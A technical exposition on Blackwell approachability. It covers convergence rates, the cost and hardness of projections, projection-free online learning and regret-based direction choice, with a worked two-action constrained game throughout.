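The proof shows that the square of the accumulated error, n·dₙ, grows by at most a constant in each round. The accumulated error therefore grows no faster than √n, and dividing it by n gives the 1/√n rate for dₙ. *Blackwell's Approachability with Approximation Algorithms* (Garber and Massalha, 2025) describes this rate as optimal.

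In the worked game, the two payoffs farthest apart are (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), so ρ = √3 and the bound is √(3/n), which falls to 0.05 after 1,200 rounds. At that distance, the average cost is at most 0.55, and the average reward is at most about 0.056 below 1 − q̄/2. The weaker bound 2L/√n given earlier follows from this one, since two payoff vectors of length at most L are at most 2L apart. Here L is also √3, so the weaker bound takes 4,800 rounds to reach 0.05. Both bounds describe the worst case. After 200 rounds the tighter bound is 0.122, while the agent in the example was at a distance of 0.040.

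### Expected and realized payoffs

The half-space condition concerns the expected payoff r(p, b), but the agent receives the payoff of the action it drew. In round 201, an agent with p = 0.05 might draw risky against 2 and end up at 0.0423, the worst entry in the table. There are two ways to handle this difference between expected and received payoffs.

One option is to run the algorithm on the average of the expected payoffs r(p, b). The proof then applies unchanged, and the bound ρ/√n holds deterministically for every sequence of opponent actions. The average realized payoff differs from this average by the mean of n random terms, each with expectation zero given the past. In the worked game, the expected squared length of each term is at most 1/2, so the typical gap after 1,200 rounds is at most about 0.02.

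The other way is to steer by the realized average, as in step 4. The cross term can then have the wrong sign in a single round, but its expectation given the past still has the right sign because λₙ depends only on the past. Perchet (2013) proves convergence this way in *Approachability, Regret and Calibration*. With the span as the constant, the expected value of dₙ² is at most ρ²/n, so the expected distance after 1,200 rounds is again at most 0.05.

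Besides the expected distance, Perchet bounds the probability that the distance ever reaches η again after round n. By the same argument, this probability is at most 6/(η²n) in the worked game, so after 12,000 rounds the distance to S stays below 0.1 with probability at least 95%.

Sources appear to disagree about how reliable the realized version is. Que-sais je?'s *Blackwell Approachability* (2017), a blog post, uses expected payoffs and adds that Blackwell's original strategy does not lead to the same high-probability rate. Yet *Approachability with Constraints* (2017) credits Blackwell with a strategy that keeps the distance below c/√t after t rounds with probability at least 1 − ε. The two statements are compatible if the dispute is about how c grows as ε shrinks. The bound on the expected square gives c = ρ/√ε. For the smoothed version, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which bounds sums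 of such zero-expectation terms, makes c grow only like the square root of log(1/ε). Kwon (2020), in *Refined approachability algorithms and application to regret minimization with global costs*, also uses this inequality for agents that randomize.

For a distance of 0.05 in the worked game, the difference is large:

| Permitted chance of failure | Rounds, from the expected square | Rounds, from Azuma–Hoeffding |
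|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24,000 | about 5,900 |
| One in a million | 1.2 billion | about 12,700 |

These round counts are proven upper bounds, so an agent that steers by realized payoffs may not actually do that much worse.

### What the agent has to see

Steering by realized payoffs requires less information than steering by expected payoffs. Perchet points out that Blackwell's strategy depends only on the sequence of payoff vectors, so the agent does not need to observe the opponent's actions. It still needs the payoff table to set up the scalar game. To steer by expected payoffs, the agent must also observe the opponent's action, because it has to calculate the payoffs its other actions would have given.

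For constrained regret this distinction disappears, because the opponent's action is part of the payoff vector. An agent that saw only reward and cost would see (0, 0) in every safe round, whichever action the opponent had played. It could not track q̄, which it needs to compute the projection.

The opponent may know the agent's mixed action p before it moves, but it must not know which action was drawn. Que-sais je? leaves it as an exercise to show that approachability can fail otherwise. In the worked game, suppose the opponent plays 2 whenever the agent has drawn risky and 1 whenever it has drawn safe. If the agent plays risky in a fraction x of rounds, the average payoff is (x, x, x). This is in S only if x ≥ 1 − x/2, which means x ≥ 2/3, and also x ≤ 1/2, so no x works.

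### When the average is already in the target set

If r̄ₙ lies in S, the agent may play anything. One payoff moves the average by at most ρ/(n + 1), so the new distance satisfies the inequality from the proof with dₙ = 0, and the bound still holds. Bernstein and Shimkin mention that the agent can use this freedom to save computation or to pursue some other aim.

In the worked game, the other aim could be extra reward against an opponent who flips a fair coin. The target then requires a reward of only 3/4, while always playing risky would earn 1. Suppose the agent plays risky whenever the average is in S and follows the algorithm otherwise. Eventually the average cost rises above 1/2. The projection direction then points straight down the cost axis, and the optimal action in the scalar game is to play safe. One safe round brings the average back into S, and the agent returns to playing risky.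 Over 10,000 rounds it plays safe only about 80 times on average and earns about 0.99 per round. The same agent still has the full guarantee against an opponent who plays all the 2s first.

The agent also has some freedom outside S, as the range of p up to 0.5 showed. If it always takes the optimum of the scalar game, it gets back to S faster but may give up more reward than the guarantee requires.

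### A reversed direction

Sign errors are easy to make because authors define the direction differently. Lee and colleagues point it from the projection to the average payoff, and the agent keeps the scalar payoff below a level. Here it points the other way, so the agent keeps the scalar payoff above a level. Mixing the two conventions gives the wrong half-space. Kroer's (2020) lecture note *Blackwell Approachability and Regret Matching* takes the normal vector from the average to the projection but writes the half-space with "≤", which describes the side containing the average. The proof that follows uses the correct side.

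Reversing the direction by mistake can go unnoticed in code for a while. In the worked round, it changes the sign of all four scalar payoffs, but the p that makes the two columns equal is still 0.05, so the agent plays exactly as before. When only the reward is too low, however, the agent should play risky in every round, and the reversed direction makes it play safe instead. Its average reward then falls towards 0, although S requires at least 1/2.

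Substituting the average payoff into the inequality is a more reliable test for the sign error than comparing the value of the scalar game with the supporting level, because the reversed game passes that comparison in this last case. With the right sign, ⟨λₙ, r̄ₙ⟩ is below the supporting level by exactly dₙ². In the worked round, ⟨λₙ, r̄ₙ⟩ is −0.01762 and the supporting level is −0.016. The difference is 0.00162, the square of dₙ = 0.0402.

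### A target that is not approachable

If the sign is right and the projection is exact, a scalar game value below the supporting level proves that S is not approachable. Suppose the agent in the worked game wants a reward of at least 3/4 at a cost of at most 1/2, whatever the opponent does. With an average reward of 0.65 and an average cost of 0.6, the projection is (0.75, 0.5), the direction is (0.1, −0.1), and the supporting level is 0.025. The value of the scalar game is only 0, because reward and cost are always equal when the opponent plays 2. The dual linear program returns this strategy, which the opponent can use to keep the average about 0.18 away from the target forever.

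Passing the test in one round does not prove that S is approachable, since the half-space condition may fail in another direction. But an agent can start without knowing whether S is approachable, which is useful because Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved that deciding this is NP-hard. The proof of the rate uses the half-space condition only in the directions that come up during play. If the condition holds in all of them, the average converges to S, even if some other opponent could have prevented it.

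### Inexact projections and approximate actions

An inexact projection can make an approachable target S look unapproachable. The hyperplane through the computed point may cut off a corner of S, and the value of the scalar game can then fall slightly short of the level at that point. If the shortfall disappears when the agent computes the projection more precisely, the projection error caused it.

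Small errors do matter over time, because the cross term in the proof carries a factor of n. It helps to keep only the part of S that lies in the convex hull of the payoffs, which, as Perchet shows, is approachable whenever S is. Suppose the computed point is always within δ of the true projection onto this smaller set, and the agent plays the optimum of the resulting scalar game. The inner product in the cross term can then fall below zero by at most ρδ, and adding up the rounds gives

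dₙ² ≤ ρ²/n + ρδ(1 + 1/n).

With δ = 0.001 in the worked game, the guarantee never gets below about 0.04, however long the game lasts. To keep the 1/√n rate, the agent must shrink δ in proportion to 1/n. A fixed tolerance in a numerical solver is therefore fine only for short runs.

The scalar game may itself be too hard to solve exactly. Garber and Massalha consider agents whose actions are, for example, the Hamiltonian cycles of a graph (routes that visit every node once), and who have only an approximation algorithm for finding a good action. The payoffs are losses, so smaller is better. In their simplest example, the agent picks a number x between 1 and 2, the opponent has a single action, the loss vector is (x, 1), and the target set is the point (1, 1). An algorithm that always returns 2 counts as a 2-approximation. An agent that relies on it gets (2, 1) in every round and reaches neither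 the target nor the doubled target (2, 2). But (2, 1) is at least as good as (2, 2) in both coordinates. Garber and Massalha prove that the agent can always achieve this weaker goal, making its average loss approach the set of vectors no worse than some point of the scaled-up target. The rate is still 1/√T, but the number of calls to the approximation algorithm over T rounds grows at least like T².

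### Occasional failures

Sometimes the agent violates the half-space condition in a few rounds and meets it in all the others. Lee and colleagues show that if there are m such errors in T rounds, the distance is still at most

√(1 + 2m) · 2L/√T.

Their proof uses the expansion above but keeps the cross term for the bad rounds, each of which adds at most 8L²/T to the squared distance. For a fixed number m of bad rounds, the rate is unchanged, but ten bad rounds multiply the number of rounds needed by 21. Lee and colleagues need this result for a problem in which the agent's action works only if it is larger than an unknown threshold h. The agent plays an action of size t in round t, so it fails in at most about h rounds.

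Their constant is pessimistic for small m, because it allows for a large distance in every bad round. One bad payoff can increase the accumulated error n·dₙ by at most ρ. If we combine this with the usual growth in the good rounds, we get

dₙ ≤ ρ/√n + mρ/n.

With ten errors in 1,200 rounds of the worked game, this gives about 0.064, compared with 0.05 for no errors and 0.46 from the formula with √(1 + 2m). If the errors never stop, the second term doesn't vanish. An agent that gets one round in a hundred wrong can be sure of getting within about 0.017 of S in the long run, but no closer.

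## What each round costs, and when projection is the bottleneck

Almost all the computation in each round of Blackwell's algorithm goes into two steps: projecting the average payoff onto the target set and solving the scalar game. Both are easy to do by hand in the worked game. In larger problems, one of them can take nearly all the time, and which one depends on how we can describe the target set and the players' actions.

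The time needed to solve the scalar game is easier to predict than the time needed for the projection, because the size of the game's linear program depends only on how many actions the two players have. In the processor problem that Mannor and colleagues used in their experiments, every 16 milliseconds the controller picks one of ten moments for switching the processor off, or leaves it on. An interrupt arrives at one of nine moments, or not at all. With eleven actions against ten, an ordinary solver needs only a small part of the 16 milliseconds. The projection takes place in the space of payoff vectors, which has twelve coordinates here (reward, cost and ten frequencies), and how long it takes depends on the shape of S.

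### Formulas and quadratic programs

For the simplest sets, a formula gives the projection. In an orthant or a box, we move each out-of-range coordinate to the nearest permitted value. For a ball with centre z and radius R, the nearest point to an outside point x is z + R(x − z)/|x − z|. For a single inequality ⟨a, s⟩ ≤ β, we move x back along a until the inequality holds. Each of these projections takes time proportional to the number of coordinates.

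With several inequalities, correcting them one after another can give the wrong point. Suppose the set consists of all (x, y) with x ≤ 0 and x + y ≤ 0, and we start from (1, 1). Correcting the first inequality gives (0, 1), and correcting the second then gives (−1/2, 1/2), at distance 1.58 from the start. The nearest point is the origin, at distance 1.41. Separate corrections worked for the target set of the worked game because its two inequalities involve different coordinates. In general we have to solve a quadratic program,

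minimize |s − x|² subject to ⟨aᵢ, s⟩ ≤ βᵢ for every i,

which standard solvers do in time polynomial in the number of coordinates and inequalities.

Blackwell's 1954 target set for ordinary regret is of this kind. The condition u ≥ u*(q) holds exactly when u ≥ u(a, q) for every action a, so the quadratic program has one inequality per action, plus the constraints that keep q a probability distribution. With a few dozen actions, this program is quick to solve. Projecting onto the convex hull of a short list of points is just as manageable, with the weights on the points as the unknowns.

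### Sets behind an oracle

Some sets have too many inequalities and too many corners to list. *Conditional Gradient Methods*, a 2022 survey, mentions the convex hull of all ways of pairing up the nodes of a graph as an example. Every linear program that describes this set has exponentially many inequalities, yet Edmonds found a polynomial-time algorithm in 1965 for minimizing a linear function over it.

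An algorithm can access such a set only through an oracle. A membership oracle, the weakest kind, determines whether a given point lies in the set. *BAGEL* (Lu, Pedramfar and colleagues, 2025) defines a separation oracle as one that either certifies that the point lies in the set or returns a hyperplane separating the point from the set. A linear-optimization oracle takes a direction w and returns a point in the set that maximizes the inner product with w. This maximum is the value of the support function σ_S(w).

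Given a separation oracle for S, the ellipsoid method can project a point x onto S in polynomial time. We keep an ellipsoid that contains the point of S nearest to x, and query the oracle at the ellipsoid's centre. If the centre lies outside S, the separating hyperplane cuts away part of the ellipsoid. If it lies inside S, we cut away points farther from x than the centre is. We then enclose what remains in a smaller ellipsoid and repeat. The number of oracle calls grows like the square of the dimension times the number of correct digits, so three digits in twelve dimensions take a few thousand calls. A membership oracle also suffices if we know a ball inside S, but it takes more calls.

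With a linear-optimization oracle, the usual way to project x onto S is the Frank–Wolfe method. It starts from any point s of S, asks the oracle for the point of S farthest in the direction x − s, moves s part of the way there, and repeats. *Complexity of Linear Minimization and Projection on Some Sets* (2021) gives the number of steps for accuracy δ as order D²/δ², where D is the diameter of S. The standard bound is 4D²/δ². For a diameter of √3 and the tolerance of 0.001 from the previous section, the bound is 12 million oracle calls for a single projection. Keeping Blackwell's 1/√n rate requires a tolerance that shrinks like 1/n, so the bound on the number of calls grows like n² in round n and like T³ over T rounds. For polytopes, the number of steps in some variants grows only logarithmically in 1/δ, but the constant depends on the polytope's shape and can be very large.

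Projection is often slower than linear minimization, even when a specialized projection algorithm exists. For flows through a network, minimizing a linear function means finding a shortest path. By the same comparison, doubling both the nodes and the edges doubles the time this step takes and increases the projection time about sixteenfold. But for simple balls, both operations take linear time.

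A projection also cannot be much easier than linear optimization. Woodstock (2025), in *High-precision linear minimization is no slower than projection*, shows that one projection is enough to optimize a linear function over any closed, bounded convex set to high precision. To maximize ⟨w, s⟩ over S, we project the point tw for some large t. The nearest point of S minimizes

|s|² − 2t⟨w, s⟩,

and the second term dominates when t is large. If no point of S is longer than R, the result falls short of the maximum by at most R²/(2t). So if the support function of a set is hard to compute precisely, the projection is hard too.

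### The hull of response payoffs

This matters for target sets that we know only through a response map. Let S be the convex hull of the points r(p*(q), q), one for each opponent mixed action q. The largest value of a linear function on a convex hull occurs at one of the points that generate it, so

σ_S(w) = max over q of ⟨w, r(p*(q), q)⟩.

The inner product can have several separate peaks as a function of q because p* changes with q. If the agent's mixed action p were fixed, the inner product would be linear in q and easy to maximize. Evaluating the function at one q requires computing only one response, but finding the highest peak requires a search over all q. If p* jumps as q varies, the maximum may be a supremum that no q attains.

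To find the distance from x to S, we can use a formula that Garber and Massalha take from convex analysis:

d(x, S) = max over |w| ≤ 1 of ⟨w, x⟩ − σ_S(w).

This outer maximization is concave, and for x outside S the best w points opposite to the direction from x to its projection. The difficulty is that the agent has to evaluate σ_S for one w after another.

In a constrained regret problem, the target set also contains every reward above the hull and every permitted cost. For a direction w = (−α, β, g), with α ≥ 0 and with one part each for reward, cost and frequencies, the support function splits into

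σ_S(w) = σ_Γ(β) + max over q of [⟨g, q⟩ − α u*(q)].

The first term is easy when Γ is a simple set such as a budget limit. The second is easy when u* is convex, because the function in brackets is then concave. u* is convex in ordinary regret, and whenever only one player influences the cost.

In the worked game u* isn't convex. With α = 1, β = 0 and g = −0.4, the function to maximize is −0.4q − u*(q):

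| q | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | −1 | −1.1 | −1.2 | −0.967 | −0.9 |

A search that starts at q = 1/4 and always moves uphill stops at q = 0, where the value is −1, but the maximum is −0.9, at q = 1. An agent that used −1 would wrongly conclude that S lies in the half-space u ≥ 1 − 0.4q. If the opponent always played 2, the agent would then aim for a reward of 0.6, which has a cost of 0.6 and exceeds the budget.

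This mistake is easy to avoid here because the hull is a straight line between q = 0 and q = 1, so it is enough to check these two points. For nonnegative α and β,

σ_S(−α, β, g) = β/2 + max(−α, g − α/2).

In the round we worked through earlier, the projection direction was (0.004, −0.04, 0.002). The opposite direction gives 0.02 + max(−0.004, −0.004) = 0.016, which is the supporting level, −0.016, with its sign reversed. The two candidates in the maximum are equal because the nearest point lies between the ends of the line segment.

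### Many opponent actions

With two opponent actions, q is a single number, and an agent could try all 101 values in steps of one percent. The grid grows quickly with more actions. At the same step size, it has 5,151 mixed actions for three opponent actions and about 4.3 trillion for the ten in the processor problem. The agent must solve a linear program at each grid point to find u*(q).

Computing a single response takes less computation by comparison. It requires solving one linear program with eleven probabilities, and because there is only one cost, some optimal solution mixes at most two actions. The response remains manageable in more general problems. Mannor and colleagues show that even when the agent doesn't know the game in advance and must approach a convex payoff set under convex cost constraints, each response can be found by solving a convex program.

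A grid over q is not the only way to search, however. By linear programming duality, with a single cost and a limit c₀,

u*(q) = min over μ ≥ 0 of maxₐ [u(a, q) − μ(c(a, q) − c₀)].

Here μ is the penalty for each unit of cost above the limit and an equal reward for each unit below it. For a fixed μ, every term in brackets is linear in q, so maximizing ⟨g, q⟩ − α u*(q) becomes a linear program in q. The agent can therefore search over μ, which is a single number no matter how many actions the opponent has. In the worked game, μ = 0 and μ = 1 are enough to produce the whole hull.

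Suppose the limit on delays in the processor problem is 1/10. No price above 10 is optimal, because the value of an unused budget would then exceed 1, the largest possible reward. A grid of prices in steps of 0.01 gives u* to within 0.005, so computing one value of the support function takes about a thousand small linear programs. If each program takes a tenth of a millisecond, one value takes about a tenth of a second, and a projection needs many values. The projection can be computed, but far too slowly for a controller that has to decide every 16 milliseconds.

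With several costs, each needs its own price. Trying every combination of a thousand values per price would require solving a million linear programs for two costs and a billion for three.

The agent could choose a simpler target, but it would guarantee less reward. We saw that, with a single cost, a continuous function is unattainable if it rises above the hull anywhere. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, a 2026 paper, extends this result to discontinuous functions at all rational frequencies. A simpler function therefore has to lie below the hull, at least at those frequencies. The simplest is a constant function equal to the lowest value of u*. It turns the target set into a box, which is trivial to project onto, but it guarantees a reward of only 1/2 in the worked game.

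### Expensive or provably hard

Mannor and colleagues call their existence proof for the hull "not constructive", because they know of no efficient description of the target set that would let Blackwell's algorithm find nearest points. Bernstein and Shimkin also call the projection demanding. These are judgements about the methods available, not proofs of hardness, so a better method could overturn them. The number of rounds is less of a concern. Mannor and colleagues quote a general rate of t^(−1/3) and suggest that t^(−1/2) might be possible, and the proof in the previous section gives t^(−1/2) for the expected distance to S.

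Tsaknakis, Hong and Zhang (2021), in *Minimax Problems with Coupled Linear Constraints*, show that minimax problems in which a constraint links the two players' choices are NP-hard in general, even when the objective is strongly convex for one player and strongly concave for the other. Finding the lowest value of u* has the same form, since the opponent's q determines which p the agent may choose. But their constraints are linear in the two choices together, while a cost constraint contains products of p and q, so their result doesn't settle whether finding this value is also NP-hard.

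Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a single point is approachable, and hardness for games with many costs follows from their theorem. We reduce the question of whether the agent can approach the origin in an arbitrary game with vector payoffs to a constrained regret problem as follows.

1. Treat the payoff vector as a vector of costs, and permit only an average cost of exactly zero. (Two upper limits per coordinate, one for each sign, achieve this.)
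2. Give every action a reward of 1.
3. Add one more action, "pass", with reward 0 and cost 0.

If the agent has a response to every q that makes the expected payoff zero, then u*(q) = 1 for every q. If it has no such response to some q₀, it must always pass against q₀, so u*(q₀) = 0. This is because removing the passes from any other permitted mixture would leave such a response.

Suppose the opponent has m actions and plays each of them once while the agent passes. Then the average reward and cost are zero. If the origin is approachable, the average payoff is at distance 1 from the target set. If the origin is not approachable, the hull is 0 at q₀, so at equal frequencies the hull, and therefore the distance, is at most 1 − 1/m. An algorithm that found the nearest point to within less than 1/(2m) would distinguish the two cases. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can project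 this accurately for all constrained regret problems.

This argument applies only when the number of costs grows with the size of the game. With a single cost, the search over prices takes polynomial time for any fixed accuracy, provided the agent always has an action that stays below the limit by some fixed margin. Even in the hard games, the agent can find its response to a given q by solving a linear program. An agent that uses these responses can therefore approach a target set even if it has no fast way to project onto it.

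Hardness can also come from sources other than projection. Bernstein and Shimkin note that calibrated forecasts are computationally hard to produce, and there are hardness results for linear swap regret, a stronger notion of regret.

### When the actions are the hard part

In other problems the target set is simple and most of the computation goes into choosing the action. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (2019) gives an early example. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy, a rule for acting in an environment, by trial and error. Here the environment returns a vector of measurements at each step, and their long-run totals should lie in a convex set. The paper's algorithm, APPROPO, runs a repeated game in which one side chooses a policy and the other chooses a direction.

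In each round, APPROPO projects once onto the target set and solves one ordinary reinforcement learning problem, whose reward is the component of the measurements in the current direction. For a target like a box, the projection takes negligible time, while solving the learning problem can mean training a new policy. When the aim is only to find a policy that meets the constraints, the paper weakens the second step so that the learning algorithm just has to find a policy whose reward exceeds a threshold, even if that policy is far from the best.

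Sometimes the agent can't compute even a nearly optimal action and has only an approximation algorithm, such as one that always finds a route at most twice as long as the shortest. As we saw, such an agent may miss the target set even after the set is scaled up by the approximation ratio. Garber and Massalha therefore settle for the scaled set's downward closure, which contains every loss that is no worse in any coordinate than some point of the scaled set.

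The algorithm shows why this is the natural goal. The agent solves the scalar game by playing it against a simulated opponent. In each simulated round, the opponent's current action gives a vector c, and the agent needs an action s with a small inner product ⟨c, s⟩. An approximation algorithm works only when the entries of c are nonnegative, but some may be negative because the entries of the direction w can have either sign.

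The agent therefore calls the approximation algorithm on only the positive part of c and obtains an action s. It then adds to s a vector that is positive in the coordinates where c is negative, to get a point v. The inner product of v with c is at most the minimum over the agent's action set scaled up by the approximation ratio. Usually the agent cannot play v, but it can play s, which is no larger than v in any coordinate.

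The agent bases its calculations on the averages of the points v and plays the averages of the actions s. The losses it calculates approach the scaled target. Since losses in this model are nonnegative and grow with the action, the losses it incurs are no larger than the calculated ones in any coordinate, so they approach the downward closure of the scaled target.

Each real round runs a simulated game whose length is proportional to T, so the total number of calls to the approximation algorithm grows like T². If the opponent's action set is also available only through an approximation algorithm, the guarantee worsens by both approximation ratios, and the agent's side takes about T³ calls. In return, the algorithm needs only an exact linear-optimization oracle for the target set and never has to project onto it.

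### Projection onto the action set

The term "projection-free" usually describes methods that avoid the projection in constrained online convex optimization, not the one in approachability. In each round of that problem, a learner chooses a point xₜ from a fixed convex set K, and then sees a convex loss function fₜ and a convex constraint function gₜ. Standard methods move xₜ in a direction that reduces the loss and then project it back onto K, so they project the learner's action rather than the average payoff.

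The benchmark is also different. Lu and colleagues compare the learner with the best fixed action that satisfies every constraint in every round:

regret = Σₜ fₜ(xₜ) − min Σₜ fₜ(x), over all x in K with gₜ(x) ≤ 0 for every t.

They measure violations by Σₜ max(gₜ(xₜ), 0), so unused budget in one round cannot pay for overspending in another.

In the worked game, x would be the probability of playing risky, with x ≤ 1/2 required in rounds where the opponent plays 2 and no restriction in the others. After the opponent plays 2 even once, the benchmark drops to 1/2 per round, which an agent can earn by tossing a coin. This is well below the hull if the opponent rarely plays 2.

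The set K is an interval in this example, so projecting onto it is trivial. Projection is slow for sets such as large matrices with a bounded sum of singular values, because it requires a full singular value decomposition. A linear-optimization step needs only the leading singular vectors, so the projection-free methods use one such step per round instead. Wang, Wan and Zhang (2025), in *Revisiting Projection-Free Online Learning with Time-Varying Constraints*, combine the loss and constraint into a surrogate loss whose constraint weight grows with the violations so far, then run an online version of the Frank–Wolfe method on it. The size of the surrogate's gradients depends on future violations, so the learner starts with a guess at that size and doubles it whenever it proves too small.

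Their bound on violations improves on the one in *Projection-Free Online Convex Optimization with Time-Varying Constraints* (Garber and Kretzu, 2024). *Projection-free Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sarkar, Chakrabartty and colleagues) reaches about the same rates as Wang and colleagues without the doubling. The table leaves out constants, and it shows logarithmic factors only in the entries with log T.

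| Method | Access to K | Regret | Violation | Oracle calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garber and Kretzu | Linear optimization | T^(3/4) | T^(7/8) | T |
| Wang and colleagues | Linear optimization | T^(3/4) | T^(3/4) log T | T |
| Sarkar and colleagues | Linear optimization | T^(3/4) | T^(3/4) | T |
| Lu and colleagues | Separation | T^(1/2) | T^(1/2) log T | T |

To halve the bound on the average violation per round, a learner needs 256 times as many rounds at the rate T^(7/8), about 16 times as many at T^(3/4), and about 4 times as many at T^(1/2). According to Lu and colleagues, the best method with exact projections, published by Sarkar and Sinha in 2026, achieves T^(1/2) for both regret and violation. *Faster Projection-free Online Learning*, a 2020 paper, points out that a learner allowed unlimited linear steps per round could use them to compute projections and reduce the regret to √T.

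Lu and colleagues reach the faster rate by replacing the exact projection with a weaker operation. It returns a point of K, not necessarily the nearest, that is at least as close as the original point to every point in a slightly shrunken copy of K. This property is enough for their regret bound, and a separation oracle can produce such a point. If regret of order T^(3/4) is acceptable, the learner needs only about √T oracle calls in total.

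These counts include a factor of (D/r)², where D is the diameter of K and r is the radius of a ball known to fit inside it. For a long, thin set with D/r = 100, this factor is 10,000. Lu and colleagues also stress that a separation oracle doesn't always take less computation than the alternatives.

None of this removes the difficulty in constrained regret, where the slow projection is the one onto S. The agent's action set is the set of probability distributions over its actions, and projecting onto that set is quick.

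## Choosing directions with a learning algorithm instead of a projection

Blackwell's algorithm uses the projection only to find the direction for the next scalar game. Abernethy and colleagues instead get this direction from a learner, a subroutine that picks a direction each round based on past payoffs. No single direction has to be exactly right, because the average payoff ends up close to S if the learner has low regret.

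### From regret to distance

The argument starts from the distance formula in the previous section,

d(x, S) = max over |w| ≤ 1 of ⟨w, x⟩ − σ_S(w).

Each w of length 1 defines a half-space that contains S, and ⟨w, x⟩ − σ_S(w) is how far x lies outside that half-space. The distance from x to S is therefore its distance to the most violated of these half-spaces. The learner searches for that half-space during the game. Round t has three steps.

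1. The learner outputs a direction wₜ of length at most 1.
2. The agent solves the scalar game for wₜ and plays a mixed action pₜ with ⟨wₜ, r(pₜ, b)⟩ ≤ σ_S(wₜ) for every b.
3. The opponent plays bₜ. With rₜ = r(pₜ, bₜ), the learner receives the loss function fₜ(w) = σ_S(w) − ⟨w, rₜ⟩.

The loss functions are convex because σ_S is, so this is an online convex optimization problem. By step 2, the learner's own loss fₜ(wₜ) is never negative. A fixed direction w would have had a total loss of T(σ_S(w) − ⟨w, r̄_T⟩) over T rounds, and by the distance formula the smallest such total is −T·d(r̄_T, S). The learner's regret is its own total loss minus this smallest total, so it is at least T·d(r̄_T, S). Dividing by T gives

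d(r̄_T, S) ≤ regret/T.

Learners whose regret grows like √T are standard, and each yields an approachability algorithm with the usual 1/√T rate. Abernethy and colleagues proved the result for cones and extended it to other convex sets by adding a dimension. The more direct form above comes from Shimkin's *An Online Convex Optimization Approach to Blackwell's Approachability* (2015).

### The farthest point in place of the nearest

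The simplest learner is online gradient descent. In Shimkin's version, it finds a point yₜ of S that is farthest in the direction wₜ, meaning that ⟨wₜ, yₜ⟩ = σ_S(wₜ), and updates the direction to

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + η(rₜ − yₜ),

where η is the step size. If the result is longer than 1, the learner scales it back to length 1. The projection onto S is gone, and a linear-optimization oracle for S takes its place.

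In the worked game, we first cut S down to the points that an average payoff can reach. This leaves a tetrahedron with corners (1, 0, 0), (1, 1/2, 1/2), (1/2, 1/2, 1) and (3/4, 1/2, 1/2), so we can find the farthest point by comparing four inner products. Suppose the current direction is (−0.3, 0.6, 0), which gives cost twice the weight of reward. The inner products are −0.3, 0, 0.15 and 0.075, so the farthest point is (1/2, 1/2, 1). The optimal action in the scalar game is to play safe. If the opponent plays 2, the payoff is (0, 0, 1), and a step size of 1/60 changes the direction to about (−0.308, 0.592, 0). The new direction gives reward slightly more weight because the round brought neither reward nor cost.

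With step sizes that shrink over time, Shimkin's bound for this learner is 4√2 times Blackwell's, so it takes 32 times as many rounds to guarantee the same distance. Most of that factor comes from the analysis. If we know the number of rounds T in advance, we can start at w = 0 and use a fixed step size of 1/(ρ√T). The standard regret bound is then ρ√T, so the distance is at most ρ/√T, as in Blackwell's algorithm. In the worked game, this gives a step size of 1/60 for 1,200 rounds and guarantees a distance of at most 0.05.

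We can even do without the step size and the scaling. The length of w affects neither the agent's action nor the farthest point, so only the direction of the sum of all past differences rₜ − yₜ matters. That direction runs from ȳ, the average of the farthest points so far, to the average payoff. Since S is convex, ȳ lies in S. The algorithm therefore steers by a point of S that is easy to maintain, where Blackwell's uses the nearest one. By the choice of pₜ and yₜ, the inner product ⟨wₜ, rₜ − yₜ⟩ is never positive, so the squared length of the sum grows by at most ρ² per round, and

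d(r̄_T, S) ≤ |r̄_T − ȳ_T| ≤ ρ/√T.

This algorithm also tolerates numerical errors better. If each yₜ falls short of the maximum by at most δ per unit length of w, the same argument gives a bound of ρ/√T + δ. With δ = 0.001, the bound approaches 0.001 as T grows, whereas a projection error of that size left a bound of about 0.04.

### Blackwell's algorithm as a learner

Shimkin shows that Blackwell's algorithm belongs to this family. Its learner is follow-the-leader, which picks the direction that would have had the smallest total loss so far. By the distance formula, that is the direction from the projection to the average payoff.

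Follow-the-leader does not have low regret in general. Suppose S is the single point 0 on the number line and the payoffs are −1, 2, −2, 2, −2 and so on. Their sum alternates between −1 and 1, so the leading direction flips in every round. The learner loses each time, and its regret grows in proportion to T. Yet the average payoff is only 1/T away from S, so the upper bound that regret gives on this distance can be far too large.

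To recover the usual rate, Shimkin adds a penalty on the length of w. The penalty shortens the directions without turning them, so the agent plays exactly as before, but the learner's regret now grows only like √T. If S has a smooth boundary, the leading direction changes slowly, so no penalty is needed and the distance falls like (log T)/T. For a ball of radius 1, with payoffs at most √3 from each other and from any point of the ball, Shimkin's bound reaches 0.01 after about 2,700 rounds, while the general bound takes 30,000. The faster rate applies only to expected payoffs, because the randomness of the agent's draws adds an error of order 1/√T. It does not apply to sets with edges or corners, such as the target set of the worked game.

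### Lifting the target set to a cone

Abernethy and colleagues start with a target set S that is a cone, a convex set that contains every nonnegative multiple of its points. The support function of S is 0 on the polar cone, the set of all w with ⟨w, s⟩ ≤ 0 for every s in S, and infinite everywhere else. If the learner only chooses w from the polar cone, the support function is always 0 and the loss becomes −⟨w, rₜ⟩. The learner's problem is then online linear optimization, the special case of online convex optimization with linear losses.

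However, the learner still has to project the new direction onto the polar cone after each gradient step. Every vector is the sum of its projections onto a cone and onto its polar cone, so either projection gives the other by subtraction. This version therefore saves no computation over Blackwell's algorithm unless we use a learner that does not project.

For a bounded convex set S that is not a cone, Abernethy and colleagues add a coordinate that is always 1. The payoff r becomes (1, r), and the target becomes the cone generated by all points (1, s) with s in S. A vector (−c, w) belongs to the polar cone exactly when c ≥ σ_S(w), meaning that the half-space ⟨w, x⟩ ≤ c contains S. Checking whether a vector is in the polar cone therefore requires the support function σ_S here too.

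The distance to S is at most (1 + R) times the distance to the lifted cone, where R is the largest norm of any point in S. In the worked game, this factor is about 2.2, and lifting also makes the payoff vectors longer.

| Where the direction comes from | Computation besides the scalar game | Rounds that guarantee 0.05 in the worked game |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell's algorithm | Nearest point of S | 1,200 |
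| Gradient steps with the lifted cone | Projection onto the polar cone | about 7,900 |
| Gradient steps with the support function | Farthest point of S in one direction | 1,200 |

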